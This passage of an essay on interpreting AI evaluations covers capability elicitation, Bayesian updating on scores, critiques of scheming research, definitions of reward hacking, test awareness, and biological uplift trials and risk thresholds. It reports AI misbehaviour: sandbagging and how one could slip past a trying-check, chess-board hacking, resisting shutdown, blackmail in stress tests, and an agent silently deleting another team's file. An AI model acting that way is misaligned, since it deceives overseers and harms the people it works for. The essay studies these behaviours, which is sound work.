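| It declined or held back | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.22 |
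| Elicitation was poor | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.805, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The evaluator has barely changed her mind, because a low score was likely under all three accounts. A colleague who started with weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 would end with about 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34. They agree on the score and how to update on it, but she thinks the model probably can't troubleshoot and he thinks it probably can, and they disagreed almost as much before the test.

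A second test can be more informative if the accounts predict different results. Suppose the evaluators improve the prompt, allow more time and briefly train the model on practice questions, and the score is still low. If the chances of this are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three accounts, her weight on inability rises from 0.67 to 0.89, and his from 0.26 to 0.60. Their views are now closer, but only because both accept those chances. Someone who thinks that training rarely overcomes deliberate underperformance would set the 0.3 much higher and learn less from the low score.

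The pattern of failures also helps show whether a model is unable or unwilling to answer. A model that lacks the skill should fail mostly on hard questions, while one that is avoiding dangerous topics should fail on easy questions that mention viruses and do well on hard ones that don't. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) develops this idea into a statistical method that estimates several abilities and biases at once from what each task demands.

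### What a model would do if it tried

All of this assumes we know what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a careful answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong when he is distracted or the light is bad, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its display on a given occasion.

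One way to allow for this is to say that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under *some* conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks words from the model's output. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers work with this definition, and it deals well with poor elicitation. But they object that it counts coincidental success as ability. Kevin might have memorized the label of every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by their condition, if the worn ones all happen to be forgeries. Likewise, a model told to answer "57" to everything will reliably give the correct sum of 23 and 34, but it isn't adding.

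Coincidental success is common in real tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks. Memorization may also explain some high scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's published figures by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The newer problems could also be harder, so the 61-point drop is not a measure of memorization.

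Harding and Sharadin's solution is a conditional analysis, in which a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions where, reliably across a range of X tasks, the model succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. For short, they say that the model would succeed if it "tried". "Trying" here means only that this explanation best predicts the outputs, and doesn't imply that the model has a will or makes an effort.

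The three accounts of the 28 matches now differ in what they imply about the model's ability. If the model can't troubleshoot, it fails under every prompt even when it tries. If it held back, it didn't try, so its failures are no evidence of whether it can troubleshoot. If elicitation was poor, the model tried and failed under this prompt but would succeed under another.

### Testing whether a language model tried

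Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output was an attempt by changing the input and checking the new answer. The answer should change if the new input differs in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. For a troubleshooting question, we might add that only the cells in one incubator are dying, which should point the model towards the incubator. Rewording the question or reordering the options shouldn't change its diagnosis. Evaluators discard the outputs that fail this test and calculate the success rate on the rest.

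A model's success rate when it tries can be very different from its raw score. Suppose our low-scoring model passes the check for trying on only ten of 100 questions and gets eight of them right, while on the other 90 it seems to guess and gets 20 right. Its raw score is 28%, but its success rate when it tries is 80%. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The ten might also be the easiest questions on the test. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

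For anyone worried about sandbagging, a worse problem is that the test can mistake it for inability. A model could work out the right diagnosis and then always pick the least plausible option. Its answer would change when the facts of the case changed and stay the same when only the wording did, so it would pass both parts of the test, and the evaluators would conclude that it tried and failed. In this extreme case the score would reveal the sandbagging, since a guesser gets about 25 right and this model would get almost none. A sandbagging model that scored near 25 couldn't be detected this way. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test can't separate every pair of explanations, and that researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model. They offer the test as one way to apply their definition and don't claim that it is the only one.

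The definition has trouble with perfect refusal. Developers commonly train a model on human preferences to stop it from producing outputs such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model try less often, which would explain why clever prompts and a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say that the model can no longer do it. To handle such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some successful action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.

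That repair makes ability a matter of degree, since a behaviour may be extremely improbable without being impossible. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability, but the product that combines model and filter lacks it. Anyone who obtains the model without the filter also obtains the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Harding and Sharadin make this distinction slightly less sharp. Strictly, they regard a retrained model as a new model, but they think that if very little training is enough, the old one probably had the ability already.

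### How much the set-up changes a score

These distinctions matter partly because elicitation can change scores by much more than a point or two. In one of the cleanest comparisons, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% of the same puzzles with about 172 times as much computing.

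A newer gap is larger but harder to interpret. According to noze, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor with interactive puzzles, while an outside measurement came to 63%. Better elicitation by OpenAI could explain the difference, but so could different puzzles or a different scoring rule. Attributing the 37 points to elicitation would require a comparison in which only the elicitation changes.

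Caban describes an experiment closer to that standard. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer the agent is supposed to help. When researchers swapped one simulated customer for another, the agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated customers also understated how well agents did with real people on hard tasks, and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

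It might seem fair to compare models by giving them all the same set-up, and the Frontier Model Forum lists consistent prompting among its good practices. Harding and Sharadin disagree, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Suppose model A scores 70% with a short prompt and 60% with a long one, while model B scores 62% and 75%. With the short prompt A looks more capable. If each gets its better prompt, B leads by 75% to 70%. I don't think either practice is wrong, since they have different estimands. -->

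 The common prompt shows what people who use that prompt will get, and the tailored prompts come closer to what each model can do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed as the number grew. Near the collapse they also wrote less working, although they were allowed to write much more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple group concluded that the models'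 reasoning has a fundamental limit, but critics soon interpreted the failures in a completely different way.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus and later said had started as a joke. He argued that the tests required models to list every move, even when the list for a large puzzle would not fit in the permitted output. Some models wrote that they were stopping because the pattern was clear, and the marking program counted this as failure. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with the boat the researchers specified. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, the models he tried could write it.

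The river objection is decisive where it applies. A model will fail an impossible puzzle whether or not it can reason, so the failure is not evidence about its reasoning. The objection about length is weaker, because the models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution takes 1,023 moves. At roughly ten tokens (word fragments) per move, that list needs about 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. The program is also inconclusive, because code for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory.

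Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. The collapse on river crossings was therefore an artefact of the test, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real.

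What the real failure shows depends on how reasoning is defined. A solver who makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will finish 1,023 moves without a slip on only about 36% of attempts. The other attempts are failures of reasoning if reasoning includes carrying out a long procedure reliably, but failures of care if it means only finding the procedure. The 2025 models are long out of date, but interpreting the results of better models still requires choosing a definition.

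### Scheming and following instructions

Safety scores have the same problem in reverse. Capability tests are meant to measure what a model could do if it tried, while many safety tests are meant to measure what it tends to try, which researchers call its propensity. Test labels such as "deception", "sabotage" or "cheating" already imply a reason for the model's behavior.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticizes research on AI "scheming", which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything that his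 own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unwittingly prompting the signs, and that Nim may simply have learned that signing a lot brings food or tickles. Researchers had not specified beforehand how they would distinguish language from signing for rewards.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has relied too much on anecdotes, lacked control conditions, left its theory unstated and overinterpreted its findings. In one study of sandbagging, a model followed instructions to give wrong answers to questions where a right answer might reveal dangerous information. That result is consistent with strategic underperformance, but equally consistent with the model just doing what it was told. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included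 unexpected moves that might be meant to confuse the opponent, and those might just be bad moves.

They also suggest a control. In several experiments, a model receives one goal and then information that favours another, such as an instruction to finish its task at all costs followed by a request to shut down. Sometimes the model carries on with the task, which readers find sinister. An experimenter could create the same conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers equally often about desserts, the experiment shows how models handle contradictory instructions. If it resists shutdown much more often than it wavers about desserts, something about shutdown matters, which supports the sinister reading.

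A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies welcomed much of this, and replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for a claim about propensity, because anyone can get a model to do almost anything by asking. One demonstration can be enough for a claim about capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be a fluke. Stress tests, including the one in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, are meant to find exceptions to a claim such as "this model always follows its developer's rules", and a single exception refutes that claim, however contrived the scenario. He added that the blackmail study was openly presented as a stress test.

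I find that reply persuasive about what the studies can establish, but the criticism still applies to anyone who quotes a blackmail rate as a forecast of how often models will blackmail people.

The two sides disagree more sharply about words such as "pretend" and "want". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. The reply accepts the comparison but argues that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what a character believes and wants, and that the helpful assistant is the character most users meet. Another researcher pointed out that deception is hard to define without mental terms, since it means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver does not. Even if both points are right, researchers still need evidence that a particular mental description predicts the model's behaviour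 better than a plainer one.

### What counts as cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty intervals are wide, for example from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 62 points.

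Faisal describes the rates as shares of scenarios, but Gray Swan defines them differently. An agent that cheats in one out of five runs in every scenario has a rate of 20% by Gray Swan's definition, although it cheated in 100% of the scenarios. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. A user whose work resembles that scenario would care more about the 20%.

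According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or oversteps a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Whether deleting the file is cheating depends on the definition. In its cyber tests, AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's stated scope or breaks an explicit rule, so the deletion would count only if the instructions protected other teams' files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, so applying that definition requires judging what the person who set the task wanted. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably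 count under all three definitions, but they diverge on everyday cases like the deleted file.

The definitions also treat mistakes differently. Suppose an agent deletes the other team's file in 20 of 100 runs, and the log shows that in eight of those it had opened a note saying the file was in use. The score is 20% if it measures how often the agent does damage, but there is evidence for only 8% if it measures how often the agent knowingly takes a forbidden shortcut. The other 12 runs may show poor checking, which is a lack of ability. Even the 8% is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced it. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models that had used a hint acknowledged it only 20–30% of the time.

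Someone also has to apply the definition to each run. AISI uses a language model as a monitor and treats its counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cheating. Agreement between two graders can be misleading when cheating is rare. If each grader labels 5% of runs as cheating at random, they will agree on 90.5% of runs by chance, nearly always because both said "no". Agreement on 95% of runs would then be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Efroni avoids graders by planting shortcuts that a program can detect, but this method counts only the kinds of cheating that use those shortcuts.

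A low cheating rate, like a low capability score, has more than one possible explanation. The model may be disinclined to cheat, or it may be too weak to find the shortcuts. Weakness can't be the full explanation. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's finding that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability". The most capable models in Gray Swan's test are also among those that cheat least.

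People who worry about severe harm are interested in these rates because of the inference in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Faisal reports an August 2026 finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is some evidence of a link between learning to cheat and behaving badly elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that a model with a rate of 8% is ten times as dangerous as one with 0.8%, or that a model which never deletes a colleague's file will behave well when more is at stake.

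### When a model recognizes a test

A safety score is harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less than OpenAI's Sol model, but also that Astra identified the situation as an evaluation substantially more often in its reasoning. The lower rate of falsification could mean that Astra is more honest in general, or only that it is more honest when it recognizes a test.

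A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test may misbehave more often in ordinary use than its test results suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and its reasoning mentions a test in 60% of the runs. If all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 40%, the rate there is 0.02 / 0.4, or 5%. If recognizing the test restrained the model, 5% would be the better forecast for ordinary use. But the runs it recognized may simply have been more artificial and given it less reason to misbehave, in which case 5% could be too high. To choose between these forecasts, evaluators need evidence beyond the two percentages about how recognizing a test affects the model's behaviour.

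The term "recognition" needs as much care as "scheming". Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study that found models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. They object that a model can classify other conversations without recognizing its own situation, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. If a model mentions testing in its reasoning during the test itself, that is better evidence of recognition, but the model may also suspect a test in ordinary use, and it may suspect one without mentioning it.

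A model that suspects it is being tested may not know what the test is for. Forkast, a news site, reports that in one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about what the evaluators were measuring in about 70% of samples, and adopted strategies that didn't suit the test. Such a model could make its score worse as easily as better, so evaluators can't correct for test recognition by assuming that it always makes the score better.

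## From a capability score to a claim about danger

Suppose the evaluators have dealt with these problems and agree that the AI model with 62 matches is good at laboratory troubleshooting. They still need a threat model to judge whether it is dangerous. The threat model should identify the actor, the steps to the harm, and the bottleneck, which is the step where most attempts currently fail. It also has to state how much an AI model would help at each step and how much help would justify extra safeguards.

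A threat model, like a construct theory, is a theory of what a score means. Two people who agree about an AI model's skill can reach opposite conclusions about its danger if they have different actors in mind.

### One score under two threat models

Two hypothetical people each want to produce a dangerous pathogen. One worked for years as a laboratory technician and is skilled with her hands, but doesn't know enough to plan the work or find out why it has gone wrong. The other is a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory. For both, an attempt has three stages: planning and troubleshooting on paper, the laboratory work, and everything else, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

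Suppose the evaluators think an AI model with this score would raise either person's chance of getting through the first stage from 10% to 40%, but would make no difference at the other two stages. All the figures in this example and in the table are invented.

| | Former technician | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and troubleshooting, without the AI model | 10% | 10% |
| Planning and troubleshooting, with it | 40% | 40% |
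| Laboratory work | 50% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 20% | 20% |
| **Whole attempt, without the AI model** | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Whole attempt, with it** | 4% | 0.04% |
| **Extra successes per 1,000 attempts** | 30 | 0.3 |

If the company adds safeguards whenever a model would cause at least ten extra successes per 1,000 attempts, it would add them because of the technician but not because of the beginner. Both columns have the same score, 62, and the same estimate of how much the AI model helps on paper. The decisions differ because the technician mainly lacks written knowledge, which the AI model supplies, while the beginner mainly lacks hands-on skill.

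Someone could accept every figure in the table and still object to the company's rule. The AI model makes each person four times as likely to succeed, so in both cases it would cross a threshold that required the chance of success to double. The number of people who might try also matters. If 100 beginners like this one tried for every technician like this one, the model would add the same number of successes in each group.

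The table also assumes that the AI model can't help with laboratory work. Suppose it could raise the beginner's chance at that stage from 0.5% to 5%, perhaps by explaining what is wrong in photographs of a culture. The whole attempt would then succeed 4 times in 1,000 instead of 0.4. A multiple-choice score provides no evidence about whether a model can help in this way, so evaluators have to study people who use AI models.

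### Comparing AI models with expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a real test much like our imaginary one, consists of requests for practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an AI model that anyone can download, describes a set of 279 VCT questions, 172 of which require an image. Reflection AI treats the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

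Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). With five statements, a blind guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being completely right. This format is one reason even specialists score low. Expert virologists scored 22.2% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and Reflection AI reports 21.1% for experts on the questions without images.

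A score of 62% on the VCT would be nearly three times the expert score, and a press release might call the AI model superhuman. The same score would seem harmless on an exam where the average technician gets 90%. But the expert score also depends on the conditions in which the experts worked. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A virologist might do much better with a week, a colleague to ask and the failed experiment in front of her. An AI model that beats the experts on the VCT is better at answering such questions quickly, which is valuable to someone who can't consult a virologist but doesn't show that the model could replace one.

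### Uplift on a screen

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models make novices better at questions like these. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based tasks with or without AI models, mostly one task each.

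On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI models, which was higher than the experts' score. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The scoring rule makes the VCT differences look larger than they would if each statement were scored separately. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, the three scores would mean that unaided novices judged about 55% of statements correctly, experts 74% and novices with AI models 77%. Whether the fivefold gain in whole answers matters more than the 22-point gain per statement depends on the threat model, because a single wrong belief might ruin one procedure and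 make no difference to another.

The comparison with experts also has weaknesses. Only ten novices took the question-based tests, and they had ample time, unlike the experts.

Two other results show why a threat model has to describe the actor's other resources. On a test of molecular biology, AI models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI models scored 25.3%, because the novices didn't get the best answers out of the models or didn't trust the answers they got. An evaluator who used the models' own score to estimate what novices could achieve would have overestimated it by a factor of about two.

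The other result comes from a long virology design task in which all participants received the key scientific paper. Those with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with AI models scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. This result is less reliable than the others because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some AI models refused to help. They suggest that giving participants the paper removed the hardest part of the task, finding the right source. If they are right, the same AI model may help someone who has to search for the method much more than someone who already has it.

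### Uplift in a laboratory

All of these tasks took place on a computer. CSIS's finding about laboratory work comes from a much larger trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model parts of making a virus. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous answers.

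Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI models having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

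Partial progress points to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

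This trial is the most relevant evidence for someone worried about beginners, and it counts against inferring laboratory success from question scores. Hong and colleagues had chosen AI models that did well on tests such as the VCT, yet they didn't produce a large increase in completed work. But if a company set its threshold at a doubling of the chance of success, the trial couldn't show whether the models met it, because its intervals include values above and below a doubling.

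The trial is less relevant to the former technician, who already has the skill its participants had to learn. The on-screen study tests the right stage for her, and its results suggest that AI models could help considerably. But its participants were novices, and neither study included people with years of experience like hers. She might recognize a bad suggestion and so get more from the AI model, or she might already know enough to gain less from it.

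The laboratory results also do not fit a simple division between written knowledge and hands-on skill. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. The AI models often gave incorrect details for that task, so some of the beginners' difficulty came from wrong information rather than poor manual skill. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching.

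Why the beginners failed affects what we can infer about newer AI models. If they failed only because they lacked physical skill, better answers from a model would hardly help them. But if the models' mistakes were part of the cause, a newer model that makes fewer mistakes could help much more, even without a new way of teaching physical skills. The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

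Trials of old AI models are more informative about newer ones when they find uplift than when they don't. If a 2025 model helps people with a task, a more capable successor probably will too, unless its developer blocks that kind of help. The successor might also help with tasks where the 2025 model didn't.

### How developers decide about thresholds

A frontier safety framework needs a rule for when the evidence is this uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It had not concluded that the model had reached the capability threshold for them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was Anthropic's own uplift trials, which had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

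Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still cites such trials to explain the company's strong biological safeguards. In an October 2026 post reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to potential attempts at misuse that the company had blocked.

It can make sense to add safeguards to an AI model that is probably harmless. Suppose the safeguards cost *C*, in money and in refusals that annoy legitimate users, and that leaving them off a model that has crossed the threshold would cost *L* on average. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed it, and the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

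*p* > *C* / *L*

If *L* is 50 times *C*, the company should add safeguards once *p* is above 2%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 5% would then say that the AI model is probably below the threshold but still needs the safeguards. "We cannot rule it out" expresses that position. People who quote it as a finding that the AI model can help build a weapon have misunderstood it.

Under this rule, the 62 matches affect the decision only through *p*, and how much they raise *p* depends on the threat model. Evaluators who worry about the technician might raise it from 1% to 10%, while those who worry about the beginner might keep it below 2%.

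Companies also differ in what they compare an AI model with. Uplift trials compare it with the internet. Reflection AI compares its model with similar models that people can already download, and rates the concern "Limited", its lowest level, if the model does not materially expand the threats that those models pose. A high VCT score needn't change that rating if other downloadable models score just as high. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release adds, since withholding the model would not remove the others. But small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases gives attackers 10% more help than the last, each increase may be too small to count as material, even though the tenth release gives attackers 2.6 times as much help as they had at the start.

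Some thresholds no longer refer to anything like a test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the research threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". To apply it, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI models, which nobody can observe. It concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident about this than before.

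METR examined that part of the report with access to a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. "The risk is low" and "the model is below the threshold" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

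A verdict about risk can also change while test scores stay the same. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict after disclosing that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for those chats. Anthropic had assumed a protection that was missing for part of the models' use, but the models had not become better at biology.

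### Why failed tasks are weak evidence of safety

The easiest way to argue that an AI model is below a threshold is to show that it fails a set of dangerous tasks. But if a model fails such a task in ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, and someone who used it for 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. This is more worrying for tasks like breaking into a computer, where an attacker can easily retry and see whether it worked, than for laboratory work, where each attempt may take weeks.

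More attempts can reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they don't show that the evaluators chose the right task. Failure is reassuring if every route to the harm requires that task. If there are several routes, a model that fails on one may succeed on another. The test may also be harder than what an attacker would ask of the model, if the attacker needs only a hint. As with any low score, the failure may also be due to poor elicitation or to the model holding back.

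Another problem is that the strongest AI models now fail very few of the available tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model did so well that METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the model's weaknesses, such as poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

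Anthropic had met the same problem in its February 2026 report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so it based its claim about their capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Staff who use a model every day may well notice limits that no benchmark captures, but 16 people is a small sample, and these people had a stake in the result because they worked for the company that built the model. Their answers also depended on their theories of what research involves, because they had to decide what would count as replacing a researcher.

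### Agreeing on low risk for different reasons

The three threat models in Anthropic's August report are biological misuse, automated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. In the third, an AI model itself causes the harm, for instance by tampering with the systems of a company that uses it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this threat model as the most formal of the three. Anthropic called the misalignment risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its AI models.

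Anthropic supports the verdict with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from the misalignment that does exist, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The argument therefore combines claims about the models' capabilities, their tendencies, and the safeguards against them.

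Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the AI models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

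The difference in reasons hardly matters for the AI models in the report but matters a great deal for the next one. Suppose two reviewers estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities. The figures are invented and exaggerate the contrast, since Anthropic's argument relies partly on limited capabilities.

| | Relies on alignment and safeguards | Relies on limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
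| The AI model has harmful aims | 1% | 10% |
| It is capable enough to act on them | 50% | 2% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 50% |
| **Risk from the current model** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Risk if the next model has an 80% chance of being capable enough** | 0.16% | 4% |

Both reviewers start with an estimate of one in a thousand. If only capability improves, the first reviewer's estimate rises slightly and the second's rises fortyfold. Developers deliberately make each new AI model more capable, so limited capability is the one reason for reassurance that they are trying to remove.

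METR had given a similar reason in its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and experience with earlier models. That was a fair argument about Opus 4, and a version of it may have been fair again in 2026. But the argument has to be made again for each model, and METR's hardest tasks could no longer set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. Reaching the same verdict about a stronger successor would require either tasks that it fails for reasons an attacker or a misaligned model could not get around, or much better evidence about its alignment and the safeguards.

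Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. If those methods are almost as likely to rate the risk as low for a dangerous model as for a safe one, another low rating from them in a future report should hardly change anyone's mind.

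## Whether dependence on theory makes the evidence circular

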